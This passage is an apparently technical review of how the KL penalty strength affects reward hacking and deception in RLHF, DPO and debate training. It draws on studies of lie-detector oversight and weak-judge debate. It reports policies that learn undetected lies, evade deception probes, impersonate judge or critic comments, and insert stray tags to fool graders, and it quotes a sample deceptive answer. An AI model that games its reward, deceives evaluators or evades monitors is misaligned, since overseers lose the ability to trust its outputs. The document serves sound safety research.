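The reinforcement learning formula gives the peak directly. The slope of d · (a − b · log d) is a − b · log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), which is a divergence of exp(2a/b − 2) nats.

If a/b is 3, the peak is at exp(4), or about 55 nats. If a/b is 3.3, it is at exp(4.6), or about 99 nats. A 10% error in the ratio thus nearly doubles the estimated peak. (The best-of-n curve is more forgiving. Its peak is at d = a/2b, where the same error moves the estimate by 21%.)

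Stopping in the wrong place loses less of the gain than a reader might expect from these numbers. A policy that stops at x times the best d keeps a fraction x · (1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. If a developer stops at 99 nats when the peak is at 55, x is 1.35 and the policy keeps 0.945 of the peak gain, a loss of about 6%.

| Divergence at stopping | Nats, if the peak is at 55 | Share of the peak gain kept |
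|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak | 14 | 85% |
| Half the peak | 27 | 95% |
| At the peak | 55 | 100% |
| Twice the peak | 109 | 92% |
| Four times the peak | 218 | 61% |
| 7.4 times the peak | 403 | 0% |

Overshooting the best divergence loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor, which is an argument for leaning towards the stronger penalty. At higher divergences the proxy score grew approximately in proportion to d. If the relationship were exactly proportional and training reached the exact solution, the final d would be inversely proportional to β, so halving β would quadruple the divergence. Setting β to half its best value would then lose 39% of the gain, and setting it to twice its best value would lose 15%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy scores well.

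The flat top is reassuring if the loss is spread across all answers, for example if every summary becomes slightly too long, but much less so if the loss comes from a minority of answers. Suppose some answers at 99 nats have become falsehoods worth no more than the reference model's average answer, and the rest are as good as at the peak. Then the 6% loss means that about 6% of answers are false. If the honest answers have also improved by a tenth, the same average is compatible with 14% being false. A developer who plans to rely on individual answers, such as a model's report on whether some code is safe to run, needs to know the rate of falsehoods, which can't be calculated from the average gold score alone.

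### Sweeping β in direct preference training

The same hump appears without a separate reward model. In direct preference training, the policy learns from pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, compared with the reference model's probabilities. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC). Instead of a gold reward model, it used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

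The win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget widened. Runs with wide budgets did best after a quarter of the data and then declined. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, and it deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A β that suits one model can therefore be far too weak for another, even with the same task and data.

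A tight limit also had a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length alone predicted a larger share of each model's departure from its reference when the KL budget was small. A policy that can move only a short distance may do so by exploiting the simplest feature that wins comparisons. The training statistics were no help in choosing β either, because among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy in ranking the preference pairs indicated which model wrote the best summaries.

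### Decaying the penalty and resetting the reference model

A developer can vary the penalty during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed β with two alternatives. One divides β by 2, then by 3, and so on as training proceeds. The other keeps β constant but replaces the reference model with the current policy, usually every 200 steps.

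In theory, i rounds of training with penalty β give the same result as one long run with penalty β/i. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β), so i rounds multiply it by exp(i · score/β), which is the exact solution for a single penalty of β/i. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06.

The experiment used the summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Gold-model win rates against the dataset's summaries were:

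| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed penalty | Periodic resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The decaying penalty, which the researchers tried only on Pythia 1B, did better than the fixed one but worse than the resets. The run with resets at β = 0.3 and the run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy scores, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. So two runs with the same theoretical optimum and about the same proxy score can differ in true quality, and the exact solution alone cannot determine the best β. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Their algorithm did about as well as PPO on the same KL-penalised objective, but a model judge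 preferred its answers.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the steepness of the proxy score. They argue that exploits tend to lie on narrow spikes in the score, where a small change to an answer alters its score a lot but its true quality very little. After each reset, the gradient (how strongly the score responds to small changes in the policy's parameters) grew, then shrank once the score had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Long rounds therefore let the policy reach a flatter region before the next reset.

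Resets have a drawback for oversight training that a summarisation test would not reveal. The case for a KL penalty rests on the honesty of the original reference model, and every reset weakens the policy's tie to that model. After ten resets the effective penalty is a tenth of the nominal one, and if the policy has begun to mislead the judge, the next reset makes it the new reference. Resets also give the developer more settings to choose. For Pythia 1B the researchers searched β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.08 without, and the length of a round also affected the results.

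### Penalising steepness instead of distance

The same paper goes on to penalise steepness directly. Gradient regularisation drops the KL term and subtracts γ times the squared size of the gradient from the objective, which lets the policy travel far from the reference model as long as it avoids the spikes. The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model judge, which saw the correct answer but could still be fooled. True accuracy after training was:

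| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first two columns of results show why β is hard to choose, since it can be too high or too low. With a reliable reward, β = 0.05 lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points. With the model judge, the same β did much better than no penalty. Without the penalty, training rewarded stray brackets and invented HTML tags that confused the judge, and the larger policy lost almost all its accuracy, finishing far below the 37.5% it had scored before training.

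Gradient regularisation did best in all four rows, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the researchers carried β over from earlier experiments without tuning it for these problems. They did tune both methods in an experiment on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts. There, gradient regularisation led by under 2 points for the two smaller policies and about 6 for the largest (59.2% against 52.8%). They had to tune γ as well as β, so the method replaces one unknown strength with another. They also acknowledge that it could steer the policy towards errors that are flat. A judge that accepts any confident answer, however it is worded, might have this kind of error.

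### Removing the reference model

Some methods use no reference model and instead reward the policy for varied answers, usually measured by entropy, the average of −log π(y). Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible string equal probability. The bonus discourages the policy from settling on a few answers, but it no longer favours answers an honest model would have written.

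*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, corrected for answer length, on the same summarisation task and three model sizes that Rafailov and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 was stable, every run with an entropy bonus over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth stabilised the 1-billion-parameter model, but the model did equally well without the bonus, so the stability came from the slower training. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six bonus sizes, even at a twentieth of the original learning rate, and never beat its starting point.

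Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds as a policy drifts. A KL penalty grows with the drift and pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy bonus gives more reward when the policy writes answers it considers unlikely. In their runs, entropy rose as over-optimisation set in. Reversing the bonus's sign, so that training penalised variety, prevented the failure in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the bonus was only part of the problem.

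Their results also cast some doubt on the earlier finding that the peak hardly depends on policy size. The 2.8-billion model was severely over-optimised at divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models were not. Each configuration had only one random seed and the objective was different, so this is weak evidence against a shared KL budget, but it is a reason not to assume one.

### Finding the peak without a gold model

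In these experiments, true quality often peaks and then falls as the KL divergence grows. As expected, the peak comes at a higher divergence with a larger reward model or more labels. But predicting its location in nats requires the coefficients a and b, which were always fitted to gold scores. The developer of an oversight system has only the judge's score and the divergence, so would have to guess the coefficients from other tasks or from a count of comparisons, as the log(pM) rule does.

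Labelling only the early part of a run would not reliably locate the peak either. Suppose the true curve is d · (3 − log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at 55 nats, but the developer has gold scores only between 1 and 9 nats. The best-of-n curve, d · (3.55 − 0.55d), matches it at both ends of that range and differs by at most about 6% in between, but peaks at 10 nats. Rafailov and colleagues found that the two types of curve fitted their win rates about equally well. A developer with noisy early labels could easily pick the wrong one and misjudge the peak by a factor of five.

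A gold model is also an optimistic stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits any gap between the gold labels and what people want, including cases where an answer only appears to do what a person asked. They add that reward models' errors tend to be correlated, so the results may transfer poorly to people. A held-out reward model used in place of the gold one on a real task would have the same weakness. If it misses the same kinds of dishonesty as the judge, both scores keep rising while the answers become less honest, and the curve shows no peak.

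## Experiments that vary the penalty and measure lying

Average gold scores don't show how many answers are false, so an experimenter has to count lies to see how the penalty affects honesty. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained language models on preferences that favour any lie a detector misses. They varied the penalty strength β and measured how many of the models' answers were deceptive.

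### A setting that rewards undetected lies

Their dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 invented scenarios generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each scenario gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them awkward, then a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an educational app has recommended inappropriate content to underage users because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that app usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background, so anyone who can read the background can check whether an answer is deceptive.

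The researchers kept 5% of the examples for the final evaluation, used another 5% to build a lie detector, and left 58,500 for training. The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier, applied to the activations (internal numerical state) at a middle layer of the original model at the end of an answer. It gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth 99.3% of the time. If the developer sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of truthful answers, it catches about 68% of lies. If it flags 1%, it catches about 91%.

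The detector decides who labels each answer. A cheap labeller, who plays the part of the weak judge, prefers lies to truths. When the detector flags an answer, an expensive labeller reviews it and marks it down if it is a lie. Both labellers are simulated by a rule that gives 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truth and −1 to a detected lie. The rule then picks the preferred answer in each pair at random, with each point of advantage multiplying the odds by e. An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for detected lies, but its formula gives 12%.)

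Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned it on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model. They then compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a reward model trained on the preferences scores eight new answers that the policy writes to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. DPO, one of the methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested, uses only the fixed preference pairs.

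GPT-4o, given the background, classified the trained policies' answers to held-out questions as truthful or deceptive. It agreed with the researchers on 91 of 100 answers, and on review they decided that they had been wrong in three of the nine disagreements. They ran each setting with at least two random seeds.

### Deception as the penalty changes

At the default β of 0.1, the result of GRPO training depended heavily on the detector. A policy trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies was deceptive in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% was deceptive in 93%. The change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive was abrupt, and the paper places it at catch rates between about 60% and 75%, depending on the passage of the paper.

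The main β sweep used the 68% detector, which falls inside that range. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With the 91% detector, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model kept the policy honest in that case, because the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to favour them.

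A weak penalty also made the writing worse. At β = 0.001, every answer used the same template, a stage direction about responding cautiously followed by "Initial reports suggest". Answers at β = 0.1 were more varied and fluent.

The experiment can't show how much a strong penalty limits answer quality. Every training example pairs a truthful response with a lie, so the policy can't learn that one honest answer is more helpful than another. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their dataset has no measure of answer quality. Their sweep can therefore help locate where the penalty becomes too weak, but is of little use for finding where it becomes too strong.

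In the DPO runs, deception stayed below 10% even at extremely low β, with no significant trend. This is surprising because β had a large effect on the quality of DPO models in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. Cundy and Gleave attribute DPO's honesty to its limited exploration, since it trains on one fixed pair of answers per question and the model's own answers are never scored. But the DPO sweep used only a detector that catches about 90% of lies, and β hardly mattered for GRPO with such a detector either. When they held β fixed and weakened the detector, DPO remained far more honest than GRPO, so the choice of algorithm matters. It is still unknown whether β matters for DPO with a weak detector.

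### The break-even penalty for a lie

The exact solution explains why a threshold exists. Because an undetected lie is worth one point more than the truth,

odds of undetected lie to truth = reference odds of undetected lie to truth × exp(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives 1,000 truthful answers for every undetected lie. Truths and undetected lies become equally likely when exp(1/β) = 1,000, or β = 1/log(1,000) = 0.145. At β = 0.1, lies outnumber truths by 22 to 1, and at β = 0.05 by nearly half a million to one. The break-even β depends only on the logarithm of the reference odds, so it changes slowly. Raising those odds from a thousand to one to a million to one only halves it, to 0.072.

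A developer would want to stay well above the break-even point, since half the answers are already lies when β reaches it. Take a reference model that lies in 10% of its answers, and a detector that catches 91% of those lies. Undetected lies then make up 0.9% of the reference model's answers, and the break-even β is 0.217. Using the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the exact solution gives:

| β | Share of answers that are lies |
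|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.217 | 50% |

The best β in this example is close to 1, more than four times the break-even value. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the reference model's detectable lies, which training could have removed, while a weaker one would introduce more lies that the detector misses.

### The premium the policy actually sees

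This formula cannot give the threshold in the experiment, because the policy never receives the values 2, 1 and −1 as rewards. Its reward comes from a model trained only on which answer won each comparison, and that model has to predict from the text which lies the detector would miss.

Suppose the reward model assigns probability u to a particular lie going undetected. It should then predict that the lie beats the truth with probability 0.73u + 0.12(1 − u), which exceeds one half only when u is above about 0.62. A reward model that could not distinguish detected from undetected lies would set u to the detector's miss rate, which is 0.32 for the 68% detector and 0.09 for the 91% detector. Lies would then score about 0.8 and 1.6 points below the truth, respectively, and training would discourage them however weak the penalty.

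The widespread deception at low β therefore suggests that the reward model had learned to recognise some of the lies that the 68% detector missed. Cundy and Gleave tested this ability with a stronger reward model trained on the true point values. It recognised about 55% of the lies missed by a detector that caught 70%, and about 35% of those missed by a detector that caught 88%. It also generally led to more deception than the ordinary reward model did at the same catch rate. A reward model that predicts the judge's preferences more accurately also better predicts which lies the judge will miss, so a developer who improves the reward model may need a stronger penalty.

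Between those two detectors, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recognition alone could explain such a large jump, but the exact solution suggests that it might. Going from 25% to 90% multiplies the odds of lying by 27, and at β = 0.1 this requires the lie's score advantage over the truth to grow by only 0.33 points.

The break-even β is the premium divided by the log of the reference odds, and a developer would not know either number:

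| Reference odds, truth to undetected lie | Premium of 1 point | Premium of 0.5 | Premium of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.434 | 0.217 | 0.087 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The same break-even β of 0.072 could come from a very honest reference model with a full one-point premium or from a much less honest one with half the premium. The real runs also ended after 150,000 sampled answers, possibly before reaching the exact solution, and their reward included a small bonus for varied text. The value of 0.05 is therefore specific to this reward model, dataset and length of training.

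### Fixing the divergence instead of β

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) extended the FAR.AI experiment to five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion. A controller adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.15, so that models of different sizes would move equally far from their references. It raised β when the divergence was above the target or climbing, and lowered β when the divergence was low, but never set β below 0.05. The measured divergence stayed close to the target.

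With a detector that caught 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were undetected lies, compared with 14% for the largest. The decline with model size was reliable for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and weaker below that. For the larger models with detectors that caught at least 90%, undetected deception fell below the reference model's own rate, so training improved honesty. These rates aren't directly comparable with Cundy and Gleave's, partly because the new evaluation also counts answers that omit important details.

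The same KL target did not prevent deception when the detector was weak, so a target that is tight enough for one detector can be far too loose for another. In one variant, the researchers replaced the dataset's answers with answers written by the model being trained. With a detector that caught about 60% of lies, the 70-billion-parameter policy was deceptive on 78% of the evaluation prompts. With a detector that caught 64%, the 8-billion-parameter policy was deceptive on 84%.

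The figure of 0.15 is also hard to reuse without knowing how the divergence is calculated, because a KL budget only carries over to another project that measures divergence the same way. If the figure covers whole answers and is in nats, Pinsker's inequality limits any rise in the share of lies to 27 percentage points. If it is an average per token, it amounts to 15 nats over a 100-token answer, and the inequality gives no useful limit.

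Hollinsworth and colleagues also examined what determined how much the final policies lied. The break-even formula suggests two factors, since taking logarithms turns it into

log odds of lying = log odds under the reference model + premium/β.

The researchers' statistical analysis measured how often the reference model told undetected lies and how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. Higher rates of either predicted more lying in all fourteen groups of runs, and in twelve of them the data could not show which effect was larger. When detectors were weak, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, but larger reference models lied less, which seems to have compensated. The researchers warn that the analysis is observational and that some other effect of model size could be driving both rates and the lying they predicted. Still, the results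 give developers a reason to check the reference model for dishonesty before tuning β.

A good detector makes the choice of β less critical, but building one requires labelled lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried detectors trained on other datasets, as a developer without labels for the target task would have to do. At high catch rates, the resulting policies told about as few undetected lies as before, but the detectors raised many more false alarms. For the Qwen models, a detector trained on the MASK dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies.

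### Putting the probe into the reward

In both studies, the detector influences only the labels and always reads the original model's activations, so the policy can evade it only by changing what it writes, which the KL penalty discourages. A developer could instead put a deception probe (a detector that reads activations) directly into the reward. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), another FAR.AI study, tested this and found that policies could learn to evade the probe. Either a strong enough KL penalty or a large enough weight on the probe's output prevented the evasion.

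That agrees with Cundy and Gleave's result, but the exact solution supports it less if the probe reads the policy's own activations. A policy that changed its activations enough to fool the probe, but still wrote the same lies with the same probabilities, would incur no extra KL penalty. So if a KL penalty prevents evasion in such a set-up, the reason is that training tends not to find such changes, and this is less certain for a longer run or a more capable model.

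*Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a policy for retracting or correcting its own hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Combined with best-of-n sampling at n = 32, this reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy becoming less prone to hallucinate. Another 35 came from placing the corrections in the text as the policy wrote it, and 13 from the corrections fixing false claims. False statements can therefore fall sharply even when the policy's underlying honesty changes fairly little.

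Choosing β by the number of false statements alone can also favor a bad setting. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) varied β while training a model to hallucinate less, with a reward that checked answers against retrieved documents. At β = 0.001, the policy learned to give short, uninformative answers, which contain few errors because they contain few claims. Honesty labels therefore need to be paired with some measure of whether the answer is useful, which DolusChat lacks.

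### What made a safe β possible to find

The lies in the FAR.AI experiments contradict a text that the evaluator can read. GPT-4o could serve as a source of truth because the scenario contained the answer, yet it still disagreed with people in about one case in ten. When a debater defends a subtly flawed research result, the judge has no such text to check the argument against. The experiments do not test whether a penalty that suppresses denials of a stated fact would also suppress arguments whose errors the judge cannot see.

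The reference models were also fairly honest, though less honest than the experiment's design might suggest. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave deceptive answers in 22% of cases. Cundy and Gleave checked some of these answers by hand and found that typically either outsiders had taken control of the assistant and forced it to lie, or the lie was trivial. With the 68% detector, nearly a third of the preferred answers used to create the reference model were lies. Fine-tuning on these answers did not make the model lie at the same rate, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure why.

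They advise keeping strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest reference model, using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, preferring algorithms that explore less, and watching for evasion with monitoring that isn't used for labelling. The advice is sensible, but they give no value for "strong". They could tell that values below 0.05 were unsafe with one detector only because they had counted the lies.

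Once the detector, reference model and reward model exist, testing each further value of β takes only about ten hours on two H100 processors. But on a task without honesty labels, developers would not know the detector's catch rate either, so they could not tell whether the choice of β was critical, as with the 68% detector, or made little difference, as with the 91% one.

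## Training debaters against a weak judge

In debate training, the judge usually sees only the question and the two sides' arguments, and training rewards whatever persuades it. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides the most detailed measurement of how this affects the answers.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems came from a private dataset that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers held back half of the problems for validation, and the judge could solve 66.7% of these itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

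They compared three kinds of training. In the first, the judge read only the proposer's solution and ruled on its final answer. In the second, a critic attacked the solution before the judge ruled. In the third, a program checked the final answer against the true one, which gave a rough upper limit for the other two. The debaters' reward was the share of eight judge votes, as described earlier.

A single policy played both debaters under different prompts. For each problem, the algorithm picked either the solution or the critique at random, sampled several versions of it, and had the judge rule on each resulting debate. It then updated the policy on the chosen turn only, so about half of each batch trained the proposer. Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so they accept a critic that lies as long as its attacks improve the proposer's answers.

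The researchers describe their training algorithm only as proprietary, and they report no KL penalty, coefficient or divergence. They mention constrained optimisation, which includes KL penalties, as an alternative to debate. They expect debate to hold up better as models improve, because it helps the judge by using the policy's growing ability.

### How the proposer fooled a judge working alone

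Without a critic, the judge score rose throughout training while accuracy rose briefly and then fell. The proposer learned to write comments into its solutions as if the judge or a critic had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The proposer also learned to use an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts, and declare problems flawed.

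In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile, in order, over the day, and the secretary types them from the top. At lunch a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, the number of subsets of letters 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But if k of those seven letters remain, the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may type it at any of k + 1 points in the afternoon. That gives k + 2 orders for each subset and 704 in total. The proposer then added many remarks that the critic could find no flaw and that the judge would find the logic clear, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

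Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If 73 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 9 of the 27 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.68. If training leads it to accept 72 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.22, even though 75% of its verdicts are still correct. The proposer's acceptance rate rises from 79% to 96%, which looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know which answers are right.

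The coefficient fell steadily in the runs with only a judge, and the judge's responses became shorter and more superficial. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer when there was also a critic. Late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called problems flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge.

The debaters also began exploiting the judge sooner when the researchers trained them on only a fifth of the problems. Their ability to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A stopping step that suits one dataset may therefore be far too late for a smaller one.

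### How much the critic helped

The researchers used the true answers to find each run's best point on the validation problems:

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on true answers peaked 4.7 points above training with the judge alone, and debate gained 2.1 of those points, hence the claim that debate recovers 45% of the gap. That percentage is very uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. If we take the published intervals at face value, the recovered share could be anywhere from about 17% to 79%.

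Those intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis counts the policy's repeated answers to each question as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison overconfident. The upper limit is based on a single run.

The 74.7% is also harder to interpret because it averages four debate runs with different settings. Three limited the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words, and the fourth used a different prompt, whereas the three judge-alone runs differed only in their random seeds. The researchers say that the individual debate runs behaved similarly and varied about as much as the judge-alone runs did. That is mildly reassuring about the choice of word limit, but one run per setting is too few to detect a modest difference between settings.

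### Holding a peak that nobody can locate

Kenton and colleagues consider the debate runs' higher peak less important than how close accuracy stayed to it. A developer can obtain the judge-alone run's 72.6% only if someone with the true answers picks the checkpoint. On an unlabelled task, the developer would have to stop at an arbitrary point, and if that point came after the peak, the loss could be much larger than 2.1 points. In the debate runs, almost any late checkpoint was about as good as the best one. For a developer who can't measure honesty, such a run would be worth having even if its peak were slightly lower.

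But the plateau may just be a slower decline. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The debate proposer may therefore have moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps. Çağatan and Akgün had a similar confound, in which the stability that seemed to come from their entropy bonus came from a lower learning rate.

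Two findings suggest that debate did more than slow the policy's progress along the judge-alone curve. Accuracy peaked higher than with the judge alone, whereas slower progress by itself should have left the peak at about the same height. The researchers also matched debaters from each checkpoint against opponents from slightly earlier and later ones. The critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. A developer could run this check on an unlabelled task because it needs only the judge's verdicts. It would show whether the players had stopped changing, but not whether their answers were right.

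Kenton and colleagues don't report a judge-alone run at the lower learning rate or a plot of accuracy against KL divergence for both methods. Either would have tested the slowness explanation directly. They also didn't compare debate with a judge-alone run that had a well-chosen KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. If the same were true here, even the best penalty would leave the judge-alone run near 72.6%, and debate would keep its small lead.

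### The critic needs a limit too

Debate needed its own constraint, a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote much longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that survives any attack.

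Their remedy was to state a word limit in the prompt and subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's hidden reasoning. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the training stable, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even within the limits, it used bold text and capitals and criticized ambiguous wording in the problems. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it was rewarded only for defeating the proposer.

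Like a KL penalty, the word limit can be too loose or too tight. A loose limit lets the critic overwhelm the judge, while a tight one can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, so the proposer gets away with it. Choosing a workable limit may be easier than choosing β, because a threefold range gave similar results and the worst failure is partly visible without labels, since the critic wins nearly every debate. On a very hard task, however, a critic that wins 95% of debates might be correct. The range is also unlikely to carry over unchanged from competition problems, where a single wrong step can settle the matter, to a long research argument.

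The best number of turns also depended on the judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's reliability held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of a one-critique debate under the stronger judge, which gained nothing from a rebuttal itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how quickly a judge's reliability declines may matter more than its level, because the weakened judge with a rebuttal started lower but declined at about the same rate as the stronger judge with one critique.

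They had less success with other ways of protecting the judge:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation.
- Requiring short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a rapid decline.
- Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not train, did no better than having no critic in preliminary tests.

When the critic was rewarded with true labels while the proposer stayed fixed, it learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic that recognises an error may still fail to get a weak judge to see it, so loosening the critic's constraints won't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

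In another test, a prompt told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak. A KL penalty towards the model's behaviour under that prompt would have worked against this recovery, and a strong one could have preserved the bad starting point. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty learned in training. A critic prompted to mislead the weakened judge did not recover, and kept inventing errors throughout training.

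### Two penalties to choose

A developer could limit the critic with a KL penalty instead of a word count. The two roles have different prompts, so each can have its own β. We can add a critic to the three-answer example from the theory section, again with invented numbers. Ordinary, superior and exploit answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and a winning critique lowers any of them to 0.1. The reference model writes a winning critique of an exploit 5% of the time, because there is a real flaw to find, but of an honest answer only 1% of the time, because it has to bluff.

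The critic's reward is one minus the judge score, so it gains 0.8 by defeating an exploit, 0.7 by defeating a superior answer, and 0.4 by defeating an ordinary one. Under the exact solution, the odds of a winning critique are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gain/β). With the critic's β at 0.5, for example, it defeats an exploit 21% of the time, and the exploit's average score falls to 0.9 − 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.73. The other averages follow in the same way:

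| Critic's β | Ordinary | Superior | Exploit | Proposer's β for which the superior answer is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.043 to 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.013 to 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.73 | anything below 0.061 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.31 | anything below 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 | none |

Even a tightly constrained critic makes the proposer's β much easier to choose. With a moderately constrained critic, the proposer's penalty can be as weak as the developer likes, and the answers stay good however long training continues. This matches the plateau that Kenton and colleagues observed, though they reported no penalty. But if the critic's own penalty is too weak, bluffing is rewarded so highly that better answers score below ordinary ones, and no penalty on the proposer can fix that.

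In this example, debate removes the proposer's tuning problem only if someone has chosen the critic's constraint well. That choice has some room for error here, since both 0.5 and 0.2 work. The amount of room depends on how much more often the critic defeats false answers than true ones, and measuring that again takes labels. If the reference model's bluffs worked as often as its genuine objections, the critic would give the proposer much less protection.

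### When the critic wins too often

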